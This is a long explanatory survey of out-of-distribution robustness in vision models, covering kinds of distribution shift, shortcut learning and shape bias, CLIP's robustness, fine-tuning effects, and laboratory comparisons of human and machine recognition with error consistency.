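# Out-of-distribution robustness of vision models and the role of human-aligned representations

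## What counts as unfamiliar, robust and human-aligned

A computer vision model is a program that takes an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the main object (for an image classifier), the positions of nearby cars, or the outline of a tumour. Developers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large collection of example images. Models trained this way can be very accurate on new images that resemble the examples. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness studies how they perform on images unlike the examples.

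A classifier trained only on clear daytime scenes might correctly label a photo of a parked bus taken at noon in clear weather. In a photo taken from the same spot in fog, the bus has a fainter outline and greyer colours, and the classifier might label it "ship", though people would still see a bus. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard robustness test built around this contrast between people and classifiers, with artificial fog as one of its conditions.

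Much of the research explores the idea that a model might cope better with unfamiliar images if it encoded images more as people do. How clear this idea is depends on what "unfamiliar", "robust" and "human-aligned" mean, and all three are harder to define than they seem.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe a collection of labelled images by its distribution, meaning how probable each pairing of an image X with a label Y is. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use, and an out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. The probability of a pairing splits into two factors:

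P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often a given image turns up, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is to be the right one for that image. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as probabilistic rather than as a fixed function of the image, because real labels contain mistakes and some depend on facts that the image does not show.

In the fog example, only the first factor changes. Foggy images were absent from training and are now common, but the correct label for a bus in fog is still "bus". This is covariate shift, where P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. It also lists less obvious causes, such as a failing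 camera that blurs its images, gaps in the training data because some situations are too dangerous to stage, and a car designed for American roads being imported into Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ.

Subpopulation shift changes the mix of subgroups within a class. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) give the example of training images of dogs that show only poodles and terriers, and test images that show Dalmatians. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) is about language, but its definitions also apply to images. It writes the training data as a mixture Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), where pᵢ describes subgroup i and αᵢ is that subgroup's share. When the model is used, the shares change to βᵢ. The dog example is the extreme case, in which Dalmatians go from 0% to 100% of the dogs.

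The two kinds of shift overlap. A Dalmatian counts as a dog under both distributions, so P(Y|X) has not changed and the dog example is, strictly, also a covariate shift. The separate name is still useful because the two shifts require different abilities. Handling fog requires a model to ignore haze, while recognizing Dalmatians requires it to have learned what dogs have in common from examples that included no spotted dogs.

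In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the reverse of covariate shift. For example, if a medical body lowers the size at which a spot on a scan counts as suspicious, the scans look just like last year's, but some that would have been labelled "clear" are now "suspicious". Better visual skill doesn't help with this kind of shift. If someone swapped the two labels of a two-class task, a model that had always been right would always be wrong, and so would a person who hadn't been told. Comparing models with people therefore makes most sense for shifts that don't change the right answer. A single cue, called a shortcut, can also lose its link to the label while the image as a whole keeps it. Grass appears with cows in most photographs, but the correct label for a cow on a beach is still "cow". In label shift, some classes become more common and others rarer while each looks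 the same as before, as in a hospital with sicker patients.

Whether an image is unfamiliar depends on what the model was trained on. For years the usual training set was ImageNet, whose most-used version holds 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings, so a painted bus is unfamiliar to a model trained on it. Many newer models learn from enormous collections scraped from the web. In one of these, LAION-400M, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images with noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage, as they report in *LAION-C*. When a model trained on such a collection does well in artificial fog, the score alone cannot show whether the model is robust or its training data simply contained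 plenty of fog.

Li and colleagues responded with six deliberately artificial distortions, such as a mosaic that replaces each tile of a photograph with another small picture of similar colour. To check that these were further from the web images than the older distortions were, they measured each set's statistical distance from the web images, which was roughly 70 for their set and 40 for the older one. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because the distance depends on how one particular model encodes the images.

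### Robustness, attacks and detection

OOD robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy under distribution shift, which can mean either having high accuracy on the shifted data or losing little accuracy relative to clean data. If model A falls from 90% on clear photographs to 60% in fog, and model B falls from 70% to 58%, model A is more accurate in fog but model B has lost less accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a measure for each meaning: the error on altered images, and the increase in error from clean to altered images. A training method that raised accuracy by five points everywhere would be useful and would improve the first measure, but the model would be just as sensitive to fog as before.

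Adversarial robustness is a different property. It is resistance to small image changes that someone computes on purpose to cause errors. An attacker works out, for one particular classifier, which tiny adjustments to the pixels will push it towards a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two side by side, with f for the classifier and x for an image with correct label y:

Corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

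Adversarial robustness: the minimum, over changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

OOD robustness is average performance over changes that actually occur, such as fog, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is worst-case performance over every possible change within a small budget. An adversarial change is tailored to one classifier and a person may not notice it, whereas fog is the same for every classifier and can alter an image a great deal. A classifier with one kind of robustness does not by definition have the other, and Hendrycks and Dietterich complain that the literature had come to use "robustness" as if it meant only the adversarial kind. Despite its title, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tests OOD robustness, because its images are ordinary, unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong.

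OOD detection is the task of noticing that an input is unfamiliar. A common baseline flags an input when the model's confidence in its top answer is low. Hodge and colleagues explain that the flag lets a car or a robot hand over to a person or fall back on a safe routine. Detection is separate from robustness, since a car can flag the fog and stop without recognising the bus, or recognise the bus without flagging the fog. When a familiar class appears in strange conditions, the model should still give the correct label. When an object belongs to none of its classes, no label is correct, and the best the model can do is return low confidence.

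### Foundation models and their representations

A vision foundation model is a large image model that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. Previously, they trained a separate model for each task. The two dominant training methods differ in where the training signal comes from.

OpenAI's CLIP learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet to train it. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both parts to make the N true pairs more similar and the N² − N false ones less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which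 meant over a billion comparisons per step. CLIP can then classify images without further training. A user writes the names of the classes, and CLIP picks the name whose numbers are closest to the image's. SigLIP is a later model of the same type with a different training formula.

DINO learns from images alone, without labels or captions. In the procedure described in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), two networks of the same design, a "student" and a "teacher", process differently altered copies of one image. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 scale up this method, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a version with 7 billion weights (*DINOv3*, 2025).

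The difference between CLIP and DINO-type training matters for any claim about human data. People wrote CLIP's captions, so the model already contains a good deal of human judgement about which things belong together before anyone tries to align it. In DINO-type training, people influence the model only by choosing the images and how to alter them.

Both kinds of training produce a representation, the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to encode an image internally. For the original DINO, this vector has 768 entries. It can be seen as a position in a 768-dimensional space, where images that the model encodes similarly lie close together. Whatever stage uses the representation next can easily handle the foggy bus if it lies near the clear one, but has to correct the error if it lies among the ships.

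A linear probe is the usual way to find out what a representation contains. The tester freezes the model's weights and trains a simple classifier on the vectors the model produces. For each class, the classifier multiplies every entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant, then picks the class with the highest total. *CanViT* (2026) describes probes for five DINOv3 models, with all the vectors computed once and stored on disk before any probe was trained. A ten-class probe on 768 entries has only 7,690 numbers to learn. A classifier this small can do little on its own, so its accuracy mostly reflects what information the representation already makes easy to extract. However, the probe has its own training images, so a test image can be unfamiliar to the probe but familiar to the underlying model.

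Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new data, which changes the model's weights and therefore its representation. It is often used together with linear probing. For example, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several foundation models towards human similarity judgements and then used linear probes to test the resulting representations.

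### The standard test sets

A handful of image collections recur throughout the research. All of them take ImageNet as their point of reference.

- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 artificial corruptions, fog among them, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-A, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, holds 7,500 real photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, all chosen because a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
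- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, introduced as a test set without a training set, holds 50,000 photographs of household objects at random rotations, from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds; 113 of its 313 classes also occur in ImageNet.
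- BREEDS, by Santurkar and colleagues, merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones and puts different subclasses into training and testing, in four versions.

These sets measure different things. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R change appearance, BREEDS changes the subpopulation, and ObjectNet removes the usual poses and settings. ImageNet-A mixes many difficulties and is a very selective sample. For its dragonfly images, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues began with 81,413 photographs, kept 8,925 after the ResNet-50 filter, and selected 80 of those. A score on ImageNet-A therefore measures performance on hard cases, not how often a model errs in ordinary use.

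### Four meanings of human alignment

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Researchers use "human alignment" more broadly to mean the degree to which a model's representations or behaviour match those of people. There are at least four ways to measure it.

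One way to measure human alignment is to have people rate how alike two images are, or pick the least similar of three (the odd-one-out task), and check whether the distances between the model's vectors for those images give the same answers. For example, a model aligned in this sense would place a lizard nearer to a fish than to a leaf of the same green.

Researchers also measure human alignment by comparing the errors that people and models make. Two observers can both be right 80% of the time but fail on different images, so researchers use error consistency, which is agreement on which images each gets right and wrong, corrected for chance. Because it measures only behaviour, it can't show whether a person and a model got the same image wrong for the same reason. Shape bias, a related behavioural measure, records whether decisions follow shape when an image's shape and texture indicate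 different classes.

Brain activity allows a more direct comparison of internal processing. Researchers show the same images to a model and to a person or a monkey, record activity in the brain's visual areas, and measure how well the model's internal activations predict the recordings. The result depends on the area, since early areas respond to edges and fine texture and later ones to whole objects.

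The last measure compares the parts of an image that people and models rely on to recognise an object. People mark the parts that matter, software computes a corresponding map for the model, and the score is the overlap between the two. A model that identifies buses by the bus stop would score poorly even if it were right every time.

These measures often disagree. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared how different measures rank the same models, and found that a model can look highly human-like on one and be among the worst on another. The two leading models on Brain-Score, a public ranking that averages brain and behaviour measures, came only 71st and 75th on the brain measures alone. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment has several dimensions, but they assume the measures are sound, and a badly made measure would also disagree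 with the rest. Either way, "more human-aligned" means little without a named measure. Averaging does not solve this, because the measures that vary most between models then decide the ranking, and on Brain-Score those are the behavioural ones.

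## Why vision models fail on unfamiliar images

### Shortcut learning

During training, a vision model can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the labels of its example images, whether the cue is part of the object or just tends to appear beside it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this reliance, which they call shortcut learning. They suspect that biological learners take shortcuts too, because related problems appear in education and comparative psychology.

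*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) describes a web game in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that helped them recognise the object. For a hare, they marked almost nothing but the head. A vision transformer, a common type of image model, relied on background features such as the grass, which are a poor basis for recognising a hare on snow.

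A vision model can learn to rely on a cue that fails on unfamiliar images because that cue works best on the training images. In a hypothetical example, a classifier must tell cats from elephants, which are equally common, using only one cue. In the training images, surface texture indicates the right animal 95% of the time and shape does so 90% of the time, so the classifier learns to use texture. If texture indicates the right animal only 50% of the time in new images, the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, which is chance. A classifier that used shape would still score 90% if shape remained as reliable.

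A learner with access to both shape and texture can still end up relying on texture alone. If texture is right in 95% of the training images, shape is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, then only texture is right in 9.5% of the images (0.95 × 0.10) and only shape is right in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). Texture is therefore more likely to be right when the cues disagree, and the most accurate rule on the training data is to follow it every time. The training images alone give the learner no reason to prefer shape, so someone has to change them to make it do so.

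### Texture, shape and the cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely on shape or texture. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which classifiers did much worse than people. But silhouettes are also an unfamiliar kind of image, so a low score does not prove that the missing texture caused the errors.

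They therefore built images in which the cues conflict. Software gave the shape of one object the texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four ImageNet classifiers sorted 1,280 such images into 16 categories, and the instructions gave the people no hint about which cue to go by. Shape bias is then a simple ratio:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

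On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three classifiers in 17.2% to 42.9%. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant". Many other answers matched neither cue, because a good share of the images were hard for both people and classifiers.

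Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture had come from the training data and not from the network's design. Another test showed that ordinary ImageNet pictures can often be classified from small patches alone. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them. When the network was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet instead, this fell to 10.0%.

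Training on ordinary and stylized pictures together also improved robustness. It cut the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, although the training data contained none of the benchmark's corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that shape is a more stable cue than texture, because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture but leave the outline mostly intact. They offered the same explanation for the robustness of human vision.

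Repainting a picture makes shape more useful, but it also shows the network a far greater variety of surfaces. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, line drawings that software extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding new styles. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on 15 corruptions.

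| Training images, besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Shape bias does not seem to be the cause of robustness. The network trained on edge maps gave more shape-based answers than the one trained on stylized photographs, but it scored more than 15 points lower on corrupted images, slightly below even the ordinary network. The most robust network had a fairly weak preference for shape. The robust networks were all trained on pictures that still looked like photographs but varied a lot in style. The main experiment used only 20 classes and a small network,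 though Mummadi and colleagues extended the findings to 200 classes and larger designs.

They also found that an ordinary network already contains much of what it needs to handle corrupted images. They froze everything except the scale and offset settings of certain layers, then tuned those few settings on one type of corruption at a time. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. This method is impractical because it requires examples of the corruption the network will face. But the result suggests that the network had learned features that withstand blur and weighted them too lightly, as the cat-and-elephant example would lead us to expect.

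*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested how shape bias relates to generalization in 48 ResNet-50 models trained only on ImageNet. The models differed only in training method, so the results were not confounded by network design, as earlier comparisons had been. Shape bias correlated with better results on sketches, renditions and stylized pictures, which lack the usual textures, but had no general link with accuracy on corrupted images. Models with more shape bias did worse on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the best model on ImageNet-A had a shape bias of only 0.17.

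Gavrikov and Keuper found that models did better on most tests if they could make some use of the finest detail in an image, which is what remains after a filter removes everything coarser. People can barely recognise anything in such images. The paper warns that the benefit may come from a shortcut common to the test sets. The comparison is also correlational, so it cannot show the effect of changing one trait alone. Still, a model can become more human-like in this respect without becoming more robust, and the reverse also happens.

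### Accuracy on the line

In that comparison, ImageNet accuracy predicted the other results much better than shape bias did. Its average correlation with them was 0.79, excluding stylized images and adversarial attacks. Earlier work had found the same pattern on a larger scale.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs whose makers followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on the old and new pictures, but every standard model did worse on the new ones. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the standard models fell almost exactly on a line (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The fit for ObjectNet, another test set, was nearly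 as good (r² = 0.95).

This matters for any claim to have made a model robust, because a method that raises accuracy on the shifted images may simply have produced a better model all round. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted set beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracy on the ordinary and shifted test sets, and β gives the shifted accuracy of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. They compare model A, which goes from 80% to 75%, with model B, which goes from 90% to 76%. To finish the calculation, suppose that standard models usually fall from 80% to 68% and from 90% to 79%. Then A has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points, and B has 76 − 79 = −3 points. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but only because it started higher.

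A method with high effective robustness (ρ) isn't necessarily worth using. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. They were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen sharply.

By this measure, most proposed robustness techniques did little or nothing to help with natural shifts, and robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness on real photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even those gains were small. On the new test sets, a model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5, and one trained with 300 million extra pictures gained nothing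 (−0.23).

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the search to more than 3,000 trained models and other kinds of task. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, they found close linear fits between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images, including satellite images from later years (R² = 0.984) and small pictures with artificial fog (0.990). In tests on several of these shifts, changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more images of the same kind only moved it along the line.

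This seems to conflict with the cat-and-elephant example, in which the learner with higher ordinary accuracy did far worse after the shift. The likely explanation is that shortcuts still work after many shifts. In re-collected photographs, hares still tend to sit on grass, so a model that has learned more about hares and grass does better on both the original and new sets. The linear relationship between accuracy on the two sets should break down when a shift disrupts the shortcut itself.

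On some datasets, models that are more accurate on familiar images are also more accurate on unfamiliar ones, but this relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested models on slides of breast cancer tissue and found that those with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a hospital with different staining and imaging. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that the relation can reverse. When the training data are noisy and contain many features irrelevant to the task, models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They also prove conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on unfamiliar data.

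### What web-scale training changed

CLIP was the first model to depart clearly from the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. If both start at 75% on ImageNet, CLIP scores about 69% on ImageNetV2 and a typical model about 63%, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points.

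CLIP differed from its predecessors in many ways, so the gain had several possible causes. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text users supply at test time, and the loss function. They could rule out the number of images because earlier work had shown that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line.

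To test whether captions make models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. They then trained some models on this text and others on the class labels, using the same pictures. The caption-trained models were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet models with similar accuracy. However, they reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so captions might still help at a larger scale.

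A second experiment partly addresses that concern. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on only the pictures from a larger captioned collection. They then searched the captions for class names, used any match as a label, and discarded the rest of the text. The resulting model used no language model and was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP on the same collection. They conclude that the variety of the training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

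Fang and colleagues' evidence suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images rather than from the human judgement in its captions. This does not show that human input is useless, because people also provided the class labels in the comparison.

CLIP may do better on unfamiliar images only because its training data already included pictures much like the test images, as with artificial fog. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing images from a CLIP-style training set and training new models on the rest. The removed images were all those more similar to the pictures in the standard OOD test sets than ImageNet's own training images are. If CLIP's advantage had come from near-copies of the test pictures, the new models should have lost it.

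The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far ahead of ImageNet-trained models with matched performance. Close resemblance between training and test images therefore cannot fully explain their advantage.

The procedure removed only images similar to particular test pictures, not every image in the same style. A sketch of a violin that did not closely resemble any test picture would have stayed in the training data. The retrained models may have seen plenty of sketches, so we can't infer from their good results on sketches how a model that had never seen one would do. With its artificial distortions, LAION-C is one attempt to test models under conditions that web images do not cover.

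Effective robustness is also a problematic measure for CLIP. It compares a model's accuracy on a shifted test set with its accuracy on an ordinary one, and ImageNet is the ordinary set only for models trained on ImageNet. Both sets differ from CLIP's training data. A smaller gap between them shows that CLIP's accuracy is more consistent across the two, which is valuable, but it does not measure how CLIP performs on images unlike its training data.

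### How fine-tuning damages robust features

Developers often adapt a foundation model to a task by fine-tuning it, which can undo some of the robustness gained from broad training. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. The reason is much the same as in shortcut learning. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to suit new training images that cover a narrow range of conditions. A feature that would help only in other conditions has no effect on the training error, so fine-tuning does nothing to preserve it.

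*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) studies this in robots. A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further on recordings of robots at work, so that it outputs movements. Kachaev and colleagues compared the action model OpenVLA with the vision-language model behind it, in scenes containing a carrot and several boards with pictures on them. They asked the original model where a given board was, and told OpenVLA to put the carrot on it.

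Success with traffic signs was 48% for the original model and 29% for OpenVLA. It fell from 62% to 32% with weather symbols and from 62% to 24% with public information signs, but stayed at 69% with colours. The comparison is imperfect because the original model answered questions while OpenVLA moved a carrot. However, the movement was equally easy with every kind of board, so a general difficulty in acting should have lowered the colour score too. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA lost knowledge that its robot recordings did not require, and kept its knowledge of colour because it was still useful for picking things up.

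Another round of fine-tuning, on 1,400 demonstrations of a new set-up, further degraded OpenVLA's visual features. The accuracy of a linear probe on these features, tested on 100 ImageNet classes, fell from 79.9% to 77.5%. The loss is modest, but it came from a small amount of training.

The obvious protection is to freeze the part of the model that processes images. This failed completely, with success rates of 1% to 5% on every test. Kachaev and colleagues think that the frozen features no longer matched the rest of the model as it changed. What worked better was to let the features change while penalising them for drifting too far:

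total loss = action loss + λ × alignment loss

The alignment loss is low when the model's vectors for each image patch are similar to those of a "teacher", a separate image model whose weights stay fixed. The constant λ sets the weight of this loss, and 0.2 worked best. With this loss, average success rose from 66% to 72% under visual changes such as new textures, and from 53% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and instructions. Probe accuracy reached 82.1%, higher than before fine-tuning. But when objects moved in the middle of a task, success was 20% with the loss and 23% without it.

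The results depended a good deal on the choice of teacher. The image model C-RADIOv3 gave the best results, while SigLIP gave about the same averages as no alignment. None of these teachers required new human judgements. Aligning a model with a good teacher can therefore improve OOD performance even when the teacher is another model, so an experiment that aligns a model with people has to show a larger improvement than this.

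### Which cues vision-language models rely on

Newer models still rely on shortcuts. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured this in open vision-language models that answer questions such as "Is there a fork?". They studied two cues that can suggest the wrong answer: the scene, since a laid table suggests a fork even when there is none, and writing in the image, such as a sticker that names an absent object.

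To measure reliance on the scene, researchers erased an object from a photograph, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked the model whether the erased object was there. Because a model might say yes to everything, they also asked about an absent object unrelated to the scene. They subtracted the error on that question to find the extra error caused by the scene. To measure reliance on written text, they compared pasted text that contradicted the image with pasted text that agreed with it.

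These measurements give a prediction for a new setting. With one cue it reads:

predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

If the cue misleads on 80% of the questions, a hypothetical model with 5% ordinary error and a reliance of 0.30 has a predicted error of 5% + (0.30 × 80%) = 29%. A second model with 10% ordinary error and a reliance of 0.05 has a predicted error of 10% + (0.05 × 80%) = 14%. The second model is the better choice here despite its higher ordinary error, as the shape learner was in the cat-and-elephant example.

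Real models showed the same kind of reversal. Across 18 of them, the ranking by error on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false alarms on objects that the scene suggests (correlation −0.15). Reliance was more informative. When measured with pasted words, it predicted which models real handwritten stickers would mislead, with a correlation of 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across nine not used to design the score. Reliance on scenes correlated at 0.78 with false alarms on unedited photographs. But on another set of difficult web images, a model's general tendency to answer yes was a better predictor than its reliance on scenes.

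Mohammad and Younis found no reliable relation between models' reliance on text and their reliance on scenes (correlation −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20), so a model that resists one cue may well rely on the other. As with shape bias, a test of one cue is weak evidence of general robustness.

They also tested whether the predictions help people choose a model, and fixed their choices in advance. On new images from two collections where the scene was misleading for most questions, models chosen by ordinary error were wrong 30.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those chosen with the new score. Contrary to their prediction, the score did not clearly help on a third collection, COCO. Nearly all the candidate models already answered COCO's misleading questions correctly, so a better choice of model could prevent few errors.

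## Laboratory comparisons of human and machine recognition

Interest in human-like vision rests largely on the belief that people cope with unfamiliar images better than models do. Researchers test this belief by showing the same altered pictures to people and models and comparing their answers. In 2018, people did far better. The best models have since matched or beaten them on many kinds of alteration, but people and models still tend to get different pictures wrong.

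### How the experiments work

Most of these comparisons follow a procedure from *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found that people were much more robust than the networks of the time. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used the same procedure in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) to build a larger benchmark called model-vs-human.

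A participant sits in a darkened room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. A picture just under 6 cm wide appears for 200 milliseconds, and then a pattern of noise replaces it. The participant clicks on one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane, and guesses if unsure. Everyone first practises on 320 undistorted pictures and hears a beep after a wrong answer. The test gives no feedback, so participants can't use feedback to learn the distortions.

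Signals from later visual areas of the brain back to earlier ones take time, so a brief display followed by noise limits this feedback. That makes the comparison more even, because most image classifiers have no feedback loops and process an image in a single forward pass. The human scores therefore measure recognition at a glance, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might do better with more time.

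Participants choose among 16 everyday categories because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds that most people can't name. A model trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 probabilities, so researchers average the probabilities of the classes within each category and take the category with the highest average as the model's answer. If they added the probabilities instead, "dog" would have an advantage because it contains so many classes.

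The benchmark tests a few people in a laboratory, each over many trials, rather than large numbers of people online. An online participant might fail to see a low-contrast picture only because their home screen is badly adjusted.

In the 2018 experiment, different people saw different pictures, so researchers could compare overall scores but not errors on particular pictures. In the 2021 benchmark, which contains 85,120 trials from 90 participants, several people saw each picture.

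### Accuracy on 17 kinds of altered picture

The benchmark has 17 datasets. Five use sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures in the style of a painting, and the cue-conflict images that measure shape bias. The other twelve apply distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, most at several strengths. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on all 17.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report average human accuracy of 72% on the benchmark. In the 2021 results, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 56%, CLIP 71%, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures 73%. The best model, Noisy Student, scored 83% after training on 300 million pictures. Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the datasets. People remained more robust on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict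 images and blurred pictures.

The size of the training set had the largest effect. Training without labels made little difference. Three versions of SimCLR, a method that trains without labels, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images, but networks trained with labels did just as well when their training images were altered in the same way as SimCLR's.

Adversarial training, which prepares a network for image changes computed to fool it, made models worse at handling ordinary distortions. The more adversarial training a network had, the more random degradation reduced its accuracy, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. These networks also had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others, so here too shape bias did not make models more robust.

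### Comparing errors picture by picture

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency, usually written κ (kappa), in *Beyond accuracy*. The measure also counts correct answers, but its name emphasises errors because they are more informative. When people and models are right most of the time, their shared successes reveal little about how each works.

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

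Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on 80% of the pictures and a model on 70%. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which makes an expected agreement of 62%. If they actually agree on 75%, then

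κ = (0.75 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.13 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.34

A κ of 0 means the two observers agree no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never fail on the same one. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so κ in that case would be slightly negative.

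The person and the model in the example could not reach a κ of 1, because the model makes more errors than the person. Their agreement would be highest if the model failed on every picture the person failed on, plus another 10% of the pictures. They would then agree on 90% of the pictures, which gives a κ of 0.74. A gap in accuracy therefore limits error consistency, whichever observer is more accurate. The measure also does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog counts as agreeing with a model that mistakes it for a chair.

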